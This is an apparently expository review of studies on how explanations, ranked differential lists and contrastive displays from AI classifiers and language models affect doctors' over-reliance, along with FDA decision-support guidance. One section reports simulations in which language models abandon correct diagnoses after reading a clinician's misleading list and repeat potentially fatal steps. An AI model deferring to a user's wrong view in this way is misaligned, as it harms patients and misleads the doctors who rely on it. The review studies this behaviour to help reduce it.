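For images, the usual explanation is a heat map, which colours the regions that most affected the score. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, point out that a heat map shows which regions the network relied on, but not which features in them. If the map marks the lower left of a lesion, a dermatologist will look for a suspicious feature there and, if they find one, assume the network used it, although the network may have responded to a ruler or a surgical pen mark in the same area.

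Separate heat maps for nevus and melanoma could both mark the same patch of brown pigment, and the reviewer could not tell whether it counted more for one label than the other. A map of the difference between the two logits would leave that patch blank if it counted equally for both. With Grad-CAM, a common method, the designer has to subtract the logits before drawing the map, because the method discards negative evidence from each finished map.

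The largest experiment on explaining a second label used text. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk for three tasks. In two, participants decided whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive or negative. In the third, they answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test, each with four options. A RoBERTa language model made the predictions. The researchers chose cases on which the model was about as accurate as an unaided person, at 84% for the reviews and 65% for the logic questions. If the model had been much better, people could have improved just by agreeing with it more often.

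Each group had about 100 people. One group had no help, and another saw the model's top answer and its confidence. The remaining groups also saw an explanation of the top answer, of the top two answers, or of the second answer only when the model's confidence was low (below about 89% for the reviews). For the reviews, the explanation highlighted influential words in a colour that matched the label. For the logic questions, it was a one- or two-sentence argument.

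None of the explanations made people significantly more accurate than the confidence score did. On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own, 89% when they saw the model's top answer and its confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of that answer. Explaining only the top answer tended to help when the model was right. When the model was wrong, the explanation made people less accurate on the beer reviews and logic questions but more accurate on the book reviews. The researchers suggest that the model's mistakes on the book reviews were obvious to most people, who may have learned to ignore the model.

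Explaining the model's second answer only when it was unsure made people agree less with its unsure answers. This did not improve their accuracy, partly because most of those answers were right. In each task, the model correctly labelled 18 of the 25 reviews for which it was least confident. People who agree less often will reject more right answers than wrong ones unless they can tell which answers are wrong.

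The reviews were also a weak test of alternatives. A reader who doubts "positive" already knows that the only other answer is "negative", so a second explanation could only add evidence. The logic questions did not have this limitation, but explaining two answers made no significant difference there either.

### When an explanation repeats what people have noticed

A re-analysis suggests that readers had already used most of the information in the highlighted words. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, begin with an ideal decision maker who sees the whole case and knows how often cases like it have each label. Software computes an explanation from the case and the prediction, so the explanation adds no information about the correct label beyond what those two contain, and the ideal decision maker gains nothing from it. A real person can gain only if the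 explanation helps them notice or use something in the case that they would have missed.

The researchers measure the room for such a gain with

$$R(\text{human answer and explanation}) - R(\text{human answer}),$$

where R is the best accuracy anyone could reach from the information in brackets. If the difference is near zero, the explanation adds little to what people's own answers already show.

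In the two review tasks, it was near zero for every type of explanation except highlights for the top answer in the book reviews. The measured effects on accuracy were also small, ranging from a drop of two percentage points to a gain of one. Highlighting words for both labels had the clearest effect, lowering accuracy on the beer reviews by about two points, with a margin of error of one point.

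Guo and colleagues recommend first collecting people's unaided answers, then choosing the explanations that add the most to them. This costs much less than a full trial, and by their calculation it would have predicted that explanations would help little with the reviews.

They also dispute the popular rule of thumb that explanations improve decisions only by letting people verify the answer. A warning that the model is often wrong doesn't help a reviewer verify any particular answer, but it may still prompt them to rely more on their own knowledge. Explanations that do allow verification are still useful. For example, someone who has never seen a Caspian tern can't check that label against the photograph alone, but they can compare the photograph with pictures of terns.

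### Past cases from each likely label

A network trained to classify images can also find similar ones. Tschandl, Argenziano and colleagues (2018), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Content Based Dermatoscopic Image Retrieval with Deep Classification Features*, ran skin images through a ResNet-50 network and kept the 2,048 numbers that it computes just before its final scores. Two images are similar if their lists of numbers, u and v, point in nearly the same direction:

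$$\text{similarity} = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

The software ranks labelled past images by their similarity to the new one. Each label's share of the closest images can then serve as its probability. If four of the five closest images are melanomas, melanoma gets a probability of 0.8.

These shares were about as informative as the network's own scores. On a collection of 16,691 images with eight labels, shares from the 16 closest images separated malignant from benign lesions with an AUROC of 0.852, compared with 0.847 for the scores. With only two images, the AUROC fell to 0.791. Showing only a few neighbours may therefore give reviewers a wrong impression of how the classifier ranks the labels.

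Retrieval can also find labels that the classifier never learned, which could help with lesions outside its list. When networks trained on three diagnoses were tested on the collection with eight, retrieval roughly doubled a measure of how well the system ranked the diagnoses, from 0.18 to 0.37 for one network and from 0.20 to 0.40 for another (the maximum is 1).

No clinicians took part in the work, and the company that funded it sells a retrieval tool. In the 2020 skin-lesion experiment, access to up to 28 similar images per case did not make clinicians more accurate.

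Nguyen and colleagues used a much smaller display, which shows the most similar training photograph from each of the classifier's highest-scoring species. They tested it with 60 lay people, who each saw 30 bird photographs with a species name and accepted or rejected the name. To help them decide, 33 people saw five photographs of the top species, and the other 27 saw one photograph from each of the top five species. The classifier, a ResNet-50 with a second network that re-ranked its answers, was right 88.6% of the time in ordinary use, but the researchers drew the test photographs from equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

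| | Five photographs of the top species | One photograph from each of five species |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right answer | 91.0% | 79.8% |
| Rejected a wrong answer | 22.3% | 49.3% |
| Correct decisions overall | 54.6% | 64.6% |

Participants who saw photographs of several species were more suspicious in general, but were also better at telling right answers from wrong ones. People accepted right answers 13 percentage points more often than wrong ones when they saw photographs of only the top species, and 29 points more often when they saw photographs of five.

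The overall gain depends on how often the classifier is wrong. If people behaved the same way at the classifier's ordinary accuracy, 1,000 photographs would include about 114 wrong answers. The mixed display would lead people to reject 31 more of these wrong answers, but also 99 more right ones. Correct decisions would fall from 83% to 76%, and a person who accepted every answer would do better than either group. The mixed display gives more correct decisions only if the classifier is wrong more than about 29% of the time.

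It could still be the better choice when one kind of error is more harmful than the other. At the classifier's ordinary accuracy, the extra rejections are worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer is more than about 3.2 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. In the biopsy example, a missed melanoma was treated as 20 times as harmful as a needless biopsy. Another option is to show the rival species only when the classifier is unsure, since wrong answers are more common there. But participants did not have to name the right species, so the experiment can't show how many rejections would have led to a correct label.

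### Examples of the top answer in radiology

In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024) showed physicians examples of the top answer only. They asked 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists, to diagnose 12 chest X-rays each, choosing from 14 options. Each physician saw three X-rays with no AI, three with the AI's diagnosis, three with the diagnosis and an optional heat map, and three with the diagnosis and four confirmed examples of that disease. The researchers call the last display two-factor retrieval, because the software must find suitable examples and the physician must then match them with the patient's X-ray. The AI was a convolutional network from 2017, and the researchers chose the X-rays so that it was right on two-thirds of them.

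| Display | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| Diagnosis only | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and heat map | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis and four examples | 69% | 27% |

The paper reports that physicians had the highest overall accuracy with examples, at 70%, but this figure covers only the X-rays that the AI got right. Across all the X-rays, the results in the table imply accuracy of about 55% with examples and 52% with the diagnosis alone. Each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 12 points or more, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

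The examples made no difference when the AI was wrong. This is not surprising, because a physician who sees four real X-rays of enlarged hearts has to notice that the patient's X-ray doesn't match them, without seeing what the right diagnosis would look like. These X-rays also seem to have been hard for everyone, since physicians without AI got only 24% of them right. A study could test whether seeing a rival diagnosis helps by replacing two of the four pictures with examples of the AI's second choice.

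Heat maps may even have made radiologists less accurate. When the AI was right, radiologists were right about 60% of the time with its diagnosis alone and 50% with a heat map as well. This is weak evidence, because each of the 25 radiologists saw only three X-rays with a heat map.

### Contrasts in words

Buçinca and colleagues tested contrastive explanations directly, on a task in which participants chose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person. The AI scored each exercise with a weighted sum of how well it matched the person's fitness, goals and preferences, so the subtraction from the linear example is exact here. To compare two exercises, the software kept only the points on which they differed, and a language model then turned those into prose.

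In one example, Natalie, a fictional 62-year-old, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and the AI recommends pilates. The ordinary explanation is that pilates suits her fitness, her goals and her preference for indoor group activities. The contrastive explanation is that many people would choose resistance training, which may build muscle better, but pilates does more for flexibility.

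The researchers randomly assigned 628 people to five groups. One group had no AI, and another saw the ordinary explanation. Two groups saw a contrast before they answered, one with the exercise that a separate model predicted people would choose and the other with a random exercise. The fifth group answered first and then saw a contrast with their own choice.

People who saw the contrast with a predicted choice improved their skill at the task significantly more than people who saw the ordinary explanation, and their decisions were no less accurate. They also seemed to learn more than people who saw a contrast with a random exercise, but the difference was only marginally significant. Answering first made no significant difference to accuracy or learning, but it left people feeling less competent and less in control. The veterinary radiologists who recorded an answer before seeing the AI's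 output had also found their tool less useful.

Better skills could eventually help people catch a classifier's mistakes, but the experiment measured only short-term learning. A contrastive explanation can also mislead, because here it is meant to show why the AI's choice is better. If lesion A is a melanoma, a sentence like "melanoma can have this pigment too, but the even outline points to a nevus" gives the doctor a reason to dismiss the right answer. A fairer explanation would add that the colours and the grey patch favour melanoma almost as strongly as the outline favours nevus. The software already computes both sides of the comparison, so the designer only has to include them.

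### Dissenting models and evidence without a recommendation

A display can also show reasons for a rival from a second model that ranks the rival first, beside the reasons for the top answer. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier work in which a second opinion, from another AI or from other people, reduced over-reliance in some situations. They also cite a fact-checking experiment in which a language model's arguments for and against a claim reduced over-reliance.

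When the networks in an ensemble rank different labels first, a designer can explain a rival answer such as melanoma by explaining the melanoma score of a network that ranked it first. If every network scores melanoma and the ensemble's top answer about equally, no network favors the rival, and an explanation that contrasts the two labels within one network would be more informative.

Disagreement between models can also be too easy to find. The two university admissions models in the previous section gave most applicants different scores. If reviewers always see one argument for each label, they can't tell whether ten networks split evenly or nine agreed and one didn't. The display should therefore show how many networks support each label.

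The computer scientist Tim Miller has proposed going further and removing the recommendation. In what he calls evaluative AI, the reviewer names a hypothesis and the system presents evidence for and against it. If a doctor asked about melanoma for lesion A, the system would show the colours and the grey patch as evidence for it and the even outline as evidence against it. The system also needs to name a rival diagnosis, because the brown pigment is evidence for melanoma over keratosis but not over nevus.

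Buçinca and colleagues describe a version in which people make a provisional decision and the AI then criticises it. People tend to dislike advice that arrives after they have decided. A recent interactive version lets people revise their hypothesis and see how the evidence changes, and it seems to avoid that problem.

Withholding the recommendation could reduce over-reliance, but it also removes the classifier's overall judgement of the evidence. In the chest X-ray experiment, the AI's diagnosis raised physicians' accuracy from 45% to 64% on the X-rays the AI diagnosed correctly. Evidence alone would have to make up for losing that help. The method also depends on the reviewer naming the right hypothesis. An unranked list of plausible labels could prompt them, much as the early lists of diagnoses did for general practitioners.

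### More trust, but not more correct rejections

Chanda and colleagues built explanations in dermatologists' own terms, and doctors trusted these explanations more but did not make significantly better diagnoses. The system looks for characteristics from a standard list, such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge of the lesion, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma characteristics. It names the characteristics it found and outlines them on the image. The researchers trained its ResNet-50 network on images from a set of 3,611 that 14 dermatologists had annotated.

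The 116 clinicians in the experiment first diagnosed melanomas and nevi alone, then with the system's diagnosis, and finally with the explanation as well:

| | Alone | With diagnosis | With diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the system | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the system was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |

The explanation raised clinicians' trust in the system's decisions by 17.5% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3%. Their balanced accuracy, which gives melanomas and nevi equal weight, also rose, but the gain was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.34). Clinicians agreed with the system significantly more often overall. Their agreement with its wrong answers rose by nearly five points, but this increase could also be due to chance (p = 0.126).

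The added trust did not depend on how sure the system was. The last phase also showed the system's certainty, yet the average trust score was 6.95 for confident answers and 6.96 for uncertain ones. Because the researchers added certainty and explanation at the same time, and everyone completed the phases in the same order, we can't attribute the extra trust to the explanation alone. Clinicians with more experience of the magnifying instrument gained slightly more from the last phase, so a detailed explanation may be most useful to people who can check it.

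Under the system's rule, a lesion with one melanoma characteristic is diagnosed as a nevus, just like a lesion with none. A one-sided explanation may leave out that characteristic, but a reviewer deciding whether to remove the lesion would want to know about it.

In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to rate the AI's help as useful but did not significantly improve their accuracy in any of the three tasks. The researchers wrote or selected some explanations themselves and showed the explanation for the second answer only when the model was unsure. With these explanations, 70% of people rated the AI's help useful for the beer reviews, compared with 57% of those who saw only an answer and its confidence. The figures were 65% against 49% for the book reviews and 63% against 45% for the logic questions. To test whether an explanation works, a designer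 should measure both how often reviewers reject wrong answers and how often they accept right ones, as Nguyen and colleagues did. With only one of these measures, reviewers who rejected or accepted every answer could appear to be doing well.

### Does the explanation match the computation?

An explanation can seem sensible without describing what the classifier did. The logic arguments in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues are an extreme case, because the researchers wrote them or adapted them from a test preparation book. The arguments could help someone think about the question, but they did not explain why the model chose its answer.

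Even a meaningless explanation can raise accuracy. Guo and colleagues also re-analysed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI. Highlighting the words that mattered to the AI raised people's accuracy by about 10 percentage points, and highlighting random words raised it by 7, with overlapping margins of error. People working alone on this kind of task were right only about half the time, while the AI was right more than 85% of the time, so anything that persuaded them to agree with it would have helped. When the AI is much better than people at a task, a rise in their accuracy is therefore poor evidence that they understood the explanation.

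The system built by Chanda and colleagues comes closer to explaining its own computation, because it derives the diagnosis from the characteristics it names. The regions it outlines are less direct evidence, because they come from Grad-CAM. To check them, the researchers scrambled the pixels that Grad-CAM marked as important and measured how much the output changed. They also compared their network with an ordinary ResNet-50 of almost the same accuracy. On average, pixels inside the lesion were 36 times as important as pixels in the surrounding skin for their network, but only 4 times as important for the ResNet-50. Two classifiers can therefore be about equally accurate while using different parts of the image.

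The characteristics that the system named overlapped with those that clinicians chose by 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as much as clinicians overlapped with one another (0.28). The explanations therefore resemble human ones, but a classifier could list characteristics that dermatologists find convincing and still base its answer on something else.

For a contrastive explanation, the test should measure the difference between the two labels' logits. If the grey patch moves lesion A towards melanoma by 0.43, covering it with ordinary skin should increase nevus's lead over melanoma from 0.07 to about 0.50. A designer can run this check on many images before any reviewer sees the display, though the artificial skin may also distort the network's output. If the lead hardly changes in these tests, the display should not list the grey patch as a reason, however convincing dermatologists find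 it.

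## Do written differential diagnoses help doctors catch a wrong answer?

The most direct evidence suggests that written differential diagnoses do not help doctors catch a wrong answer. In a 2026 experiment, radiologists who saw a language model's five ranked diagnoses accepted its wrong top answers far more often than radiologists who saw a single diagnosis. But the experiment included few wrong answers, and other research has found that doctors write better lists of their own after reading a model's list.

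A differential diagnosis is a list of the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, usually with the most likely first. Doctors use it to avoid settling on the first diagnosis that seems to fit, and they cross conditions off as test results arrive. A classifier's ranked labels resemble this list. For lesion A from the first section, the differential would be nevus and melanoma.

### How a language model writes a differential

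A classifier scores every label on a fixed list, and its top answer stays the same however much of the ranking a designer displays. A language model writes its list word by word in response to an instruction. It can name any condition, but it does not calculate a probability for each one and sort them. The order probably reflects patterns in its training text. So although a list of five diagnoses looks like a top-k list, nobody knows its coverage until they test it on past cases.

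The instruction given to a model can also change its top answer. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave GPT-4 the same 20 cases with three different instructions. Its top answer was right in 15 cases when it gave one diagnosis, in 13 when it listed five, and in 16 when it explained its reasoning step by step. With so few cases, these differences could be due to chance.

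One of the cases was a 59-year-old woman with a painful right eye that had been blind for years. Scans showed a mass behind the eye and others in her liver, lymph nodes and spine. She had uveal melanoma, a cancer of the eye, which had spread. The three outputs were:

| Instruction | GPT-4's answer |
|---|---|
| One diagnosis | Metastatic cancer, probably from the eye and possibly a melanoma |
| Five ranked diagnoses | Metastatic carcinoma, orbital lymphoma, orbital pseudotumor, orbital sarcoma, sarcoidosis |
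| Step-by-step reasoning | Metastatic ocular melanoma, followed by six supporting points |

Melanoma is not on the list. Each of the five diagnoses has a sentence or two of explanation, which presents metastatic carcinoma as the best fit and gives reasons the other four are less likely.

### An experiment with 101 radiologists

Spitzer and colleagues recruited 101 American radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, through a market research firm in late 2025. The study used a February 2024 version of GPT-4, and newer, better models were already available. The cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, and each had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. The radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

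The researchers randomly assigned 24 radiologists to work without help, 24 to see one diagnosis, 30 to see five ranked diagnoses and 23 to see step-by-step reasoning. The single diagnosis came with a very brief explanation or none. The researchers left all the model's mistakes in.

| | One diagnosis | Five ranked diagnoses | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the model's top answer was right | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
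| Average length of the output | 63 words | 209 words | 189 words |
| Radiologists' accuracy compared with no help | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| Followed a right top answer | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Followed a wrong top answer | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges in the last two rows separate cases in which the model's explanation was correct from those in which it contained errors. (When the reasoning led to a wrong diagnosis, the explanation always contained errors, so that cell has one figure.)

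Only the gain from reasoning was larger than chance would easily explain (95% range 5.3 to 19.2 points). The range for the list was −4.0 to 9.0. Reasoning also improved accuracy by 9.7 points more than the list did (p = 0.004) and by 7.2 points more than the single diagnosis did (p = 0.040). The pattern was similar for general radiologists and specialists. The radiologists found the three formats about equally helpful. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group.

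Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians judge whether the model is right. The last row of the table only partly supports this. Radiologists who read the reasoning followed wrong answers much less often than those who read the list, but about as often as those who saw one diagnosis with little or no explanation.

Errors in the reasoning did not seem to make radiologists less likely to follow a correct diagnosis either. They followed it in 94.0% of assessments when the reasoning contained errors and in 90.8% when it did not. If they were using the reasoning to check the diagnosis, errors should have made them more doubtful. They may have recognised the correct diagnosis from the images and ignored the text.

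### How much of the gap comes from the format?

The radiologists who read the reasoning had a better adviser, since the model's top answer was right in three more of the 20 cases than it was for the list. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Radiologists with a list followed a right top answer in at least 75% of assessments. They followed a wrong one in at least 63%, so at most 37% of their answers in those cases can have been right. Three more right top answers in 20 cases would therefore have raised their accuracy by at least

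$$\tfrac{3}{20} \times (75 - 37) \approx 6 \text{ points},$$

if they had responded to those three cases as they did to the others. That is more than half of the 9.7-point gap between the two formats.

Reasoning still outperformed both other formats after the researchers adjusted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were right in each case. But by default, the paper counts a list as right if any of its five diagnoses is right. Under that rule, the lists were right in 16 cases, the same as the reasoning. If the adjustment used this rule, it treated three lists with a wrong top answer as right, so it did not remove the list's main disadvantage.

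A simpler check included only the cases in which all three formats gave a correct diagnosis and explanation, or all three gave incorrect ones. Radiologists were right in 77.6% of these assessments without help, 89.6% with one diagnosis, 95.8% with the list and 94.0% with reasoning, so reasoning no longer had an advantage over the list. The percentages and group sizes suggest that only eight cases were left, and the model was probably right in nearly all of them, given the high accuracy. The check shows that a list does no harm when the model is right, but it provides almost no evidence about the list's effect when the model is wrong.

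Another check adjusted for factors including the time radiologists took and the length of the model's output. After this adjustment, radiologists scored 4.8 points lower with the list than with no help, and 4.6 points higher with reasoning than with no help. These figures are hard to interpret because a list differs from a single diagnosis partly in its length.

The finding about wrong answers depends on seven cases for the list, five for the single diagnosis and four for reasoning. Although 30 radiologists saw each list, they all saw the same few mistakes. The model's settings also allowed some randomness, so running it again could have produced different mistakes. A p-value based on differences between radiologists doesn't account for either problem, so the result might hold for other radiologists who saw the same lists but not for another 20 patients.

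The wrong answers may also have been more tempting in some groups than in others. A model that has to name five conditions may choose broader ones, such as "metastatic carcinoma" for the woman with the eye cancer. A radiologist could easily write something similar without help, and the main analysis accepted only fully correct answers. Accuracy compared much the same way when the researchers also counted partly correct answers as right. But they did not collect the radiologists' answers before showing them the model's, so some of the agreement with wrong answers may not have been over-reliance. A better test would show every group the same wrong top answer, with or without four alternatives below it.

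### Does a list seem complete?

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses creates an illusion of completeness. They argue that five options should seem more complete than a shorter list. A radiologist who reads five named diagnoses may consider only those, even if none fits well, while one who reads the reasoning for a single diagnosis and notices that something doesn't fit is free to think of others. The idea comes from research by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff on how people judge the completeness of fault trees, which are branching diagrams of the ways something can go wrong.

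The ImageNet experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives this idea some independent support. Participants who saw a list searched for other labels much less often than those who saw only the top answer. The participants were lay people labelling photographs, but they could all see that other labels were available.

However, the illusion can explain only part of the result in radiology. In four of the seven cases where the list's top answer was wrong, the right diagnosis was missing from the list. In the other three it was second, so a radiologist who considered only the listed diagnoses would still have seen it. Believing the list is complete also gives no reason to choose the first diagnosis over the other four, yet the figures of 63% to 80% are for agreement with the first.

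The written reasons may explain this better. In the published example, the model gives a reason to doubt each alternative, so the list works as a defence of the top answer. The previous section described the same danger in contrastive explanations. According to the paper's discussion, the list offered no explicit reasoning for each diagnosis, but the results section and the example show that each had a short justification.

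The two explanations lead to different remedies. If the list seems too complete, a designer could add a line for "something else" or show fewer diagnoses. Dropping the third, fourth and fifth diagnoses would not have removed the right one in any of these 20 cases. If the reasons favour the top answer too strongly, the designer should ask for the strongest evidence for each alternative. An experiment could compare both changes with the original list, and should separate cases in which the right diagnosis is missing from cases in which it ranks second.

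Spitzer and colleagues also suggest that lists may be more suitable when models become more accurate. Wrong top answers would then be rarer, but doctors might become less alert to them.

### When doctors write a list of their own

McDuff and colleagues found more favourable evidence for lists. In their experiment, clinicians who saw a language model's differential wrote better differentials, but Spitzer and colleagues point out that the clinicians sometimes still did worse than the model alone.

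The two results are compatible because the doctors had different tasks. Clinicians writing a differential, like the residents who used Quick Medical Reference, can add a condition without dropping any of their own, while the radiologists had to name one diagnosis. A better differential can lead to better care, because a doctor may order a test for the third condition on it. But a doctor can improve a differential by adding a condition and still rank a wrong diagnosis first, so the improvement doesn't show that lists help doctors catch wrong answers.

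In Everett and colleagues' trial of early and late advice, a customised GPT-4 put every diagnosis from the doctor's list and its own into one table. For each diagnosis, the table showed whether the doctor, the model or both had proposed it, with a brief critique of the evidence for and against. Doctors could then question the system before giving their final answers.

This table avoids two weaknesses of the lists in the radiology experiment. It includes the doctor's own ideas, so the doctor doesn't have to remember them while reading other suggestions. It also shows where the doctor's answers differ from the model's. But doctors in both groups could see the table, so the trial can't show how much it added to the model's ordinary list.

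Everett and colleagues support their design indirectly, by comparing their results with those of a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues that used the same written cases and scoring. Doctors in that trial did not improve significantly with an ordinary version of GPT-4. Baseline scores were similar, with doctors using conventional resources scoring about 75% in both trials and the model alone reaching a median of 92% in the earlier trial and 89.5% in the later one. Everett and colleagues attribute the gain in their own trial to the way their system worked with doctors. But their doctors may also have got more from the model because they had more experience with AI. About 32% of doctors in the 2024 trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one.

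The gain came largely from fewer very low scores, which suggests that the system helped doctors avoid their worst mistakes. But only two of the 19 possible points for each case were for the final diagnosis. Graders also awarded points for each plausible diagnosis, for findings that supported or opposed it, and for sensible next steps. A doctor could therefore gain several points by copying good material from the model's list without detecting any error in it. Doctors with the system did no better than the model alone.

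### When the model has already read the doctor's list

A combined table is most useful if its two lists are independent. If the model copied a diagnosis from the doctor, marking it "both" in the table is misleading.

Everett and colleagues checked a sample of 58 cases. When the model received the doctor's answers along with the case, all three of the doctor's diagnoses also appeared in the model's supposedly independent list 48% of the time. When the model answered first, the figure was 3%. The system also failed to show the combined table in 10% of the cases where the doctor answered first.

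Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, studied this problem in simulations with newer models. They used 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 configurations of eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model first wrote a differential from the case alone. It then wrote another after seeing a clinician's list, with instructions to do its own analysis. One version of the clinician's list included the right diagnosis, and another left it out.

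The list with the right diagnosis raised the share of model lists that included it by 20.4 points on average. Much of this could be copying, since the answer was already in the text. The list without it lowered the share by 5.4 points on average, but the models differed greatly:

| Model | Change after a list without the right diagnosis |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −29.8 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −17.2 points |
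| GPT-5 without extra reasoning | −10.4 points |
| GPT-5 with more reasoning | −1.7 to −4.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.6 to −4.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | +0.2 points |

More recent models were generally harder to mislead. Extra reasoning made GPT-5 more resistant but had no consistent effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. "Reasoning" here means computation before the answer, not the written explanations that radiologists read. After seeing the misleading list, 13 of the 21 configurations also ranked the right diagnosis first significantly less often.

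The models also repeated harmful advice. The misleading version included next steps that an inexperienced doctor might suggest, and clinicians rated how much harm each could cause. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the steps that could lead to death, while Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning repeated 11.1%. If a model repeats a doctor's dangerous plan, the doctor might take that as confirmation.

Two remedies worked in the simulations. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure restored the accuracy lost to misleading lists and kept the benefit of good lists in the three models that the researchers tried. The other remedy was to run each model 20 times and discard any harmful step that did not appear in more than half of the runs. The models then repeated an average of 5.3% of the potentially fatal steps, down from 32.1%.

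Running the model repeatedly could also give doctors some of the information that a single written differential lacks. If melanoma appears first in 11 of 20 lists and nevus in the other nine, a doctor learns that the choice is close. These frequencies would need the same calibration checks as a classifier's scores, because a model can make the same mistake every time. No doctors used the lists in these simulations, so the results show how a model's advice changes but not whether doctors would notice.

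### Lists and single answers in US regulation

American rules give developers a reason to show a list whether or not it helps doctors. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or certain signals and patterns such as heart traces.
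2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets them review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

In 2022 guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided that software fails the third criterion if it gives one specific diagnosis or treatment, but can pass if it gives a list of options, ranked or unranked. The FDA was concerned about automation bias, or over-reliance on an automated suggestion, and argued that users may be more likely to accept a single output without considering other information. It also treated a risk score for a specific disease as a single output.

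In the radiology experiment, however, radiologists with a list followed wrong answers at least twice as often as those with one diagnosis. The experiment is too small to prove that lists generally increase over-reliance, but it casts doubt on the assumption that they reduce it. *Global Life Sciences Update* (2022), from the American law firm Sidley, had already objected to the rule on other grounds, arguing that adding unlikely options to a list could do more harm than good when one outcome is by far the most likely.

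The FDA replaced this guidance with *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), say in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that the agency published the revision on 6 January and reissued it on 29 January. Lists still meet the third criterion, and a single output fails it. But if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements.

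Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) compared the two versions of the guidance in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. They found that the FDA had removed the passage contrasting a single output with a list and moved its discussion of automation bias to the fourth criterion. The guidance is not legally binding, and they note that the agency could withdraw its leniency later because single outputs still don't qualify for the exemption itself.

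Most of the systems in the earlier sections would gain nothing from showing a list, because they analyse medical images and so fail the first criterion. The FDA's current text (2026) specifically mentions dermatology and pathology images. A skin-lesion classifier is therefore a device whether it shows one label or seven, and so is a language model that reads CT scans to make a diagnosis. The choice between a list and a single answer matters for software that works from written symptoms, routine vital signs and laboratory results, as in the written cases in the trial by Everett and colleagues. Software of this kind is still a device if it supports urgent decisions, because the doctor would have too little time to review the basis for the advice.

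The FDA gives the example of a program that may show several diagnoses, or only one when the alternatives are "highly improbable". *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), from another law firm, Covington, points out that the guidance does not explain how developers should decide when a single recommendation is clinically appropriate.

A developer could use prediction sets to decide when to show a single diagnosis, for example only when a set with 99% coverage contains one label, and then check this coverage on past patients. This method requires scores, which a language model's written differential doesn't have, and a stricter standard for dangerous conditions. In the biopsy example, a 5% probability of melanoma was enough to justify removing the lesion, so a developer who left out every diagnosis below 10% would hide the one that should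 decide the treatment.

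## What should reviewers see when experts disagree about the right answer?

When experts disagree about a case, reviewers should see how the experts' opinions divide instead of a single label chosen by vote. They need a different warning when the classifier has had little training on similar cases, because that situation calls for a different response. Clinicians in a 2026 survey wanted different displays for the two situations, but no published experiment seems to have tested yet whether distinguishing them improves decisions.

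### What a majority vote hides

Suppose ten dermatologists look at two lesions and call each one a nevus or a melanoma. The usual way to produce a reference label is to take the majority:

| Votes (nevus to melanoma) | Reference label | Vote shares | Reviewer who answers "melanoma" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 0 | Nevus | 100% and 0% | Wrong |
| 6 to 4 | Nevus | 60% and 40% | Wrong |

The classifier learns the same thing from both lesions. If its top answer is nevus and a reviewer overrides it, an experiment counts the override as under-reliance in both cases, even though four of the ten experts would agree with the reviewer on the second lesion.

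Majority labels can also make a classifier look better than the experts who supplied them. Suppose the panel labels 100 lesions, agrees on 70 and splits 6 to 4 on the other 30. A classifier that always gives the majority label scores 100%. Another dermatologist, who is as likely to choose each label as a random panel member, will side with the majority on about 18 of the 30 and score about 88%. If each is scored instead by how often they agree with one randomly chosen panel member, the classifier gets 88% and the dermatologist about 85.6%, which reduces the gap from 12 points to 2.4.

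*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that experts can score high only on cases where the reference answer is fairly certain. Where it is very uncertain, an expert may score no better than someone who labels at random. If experts split 5 to 5 between two labels, for example, an expert matches the reference half the time, no better than a coin flip. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really ‘True’?*, warned against treating expert labels as objective when the knowledge behind them is uncertain.

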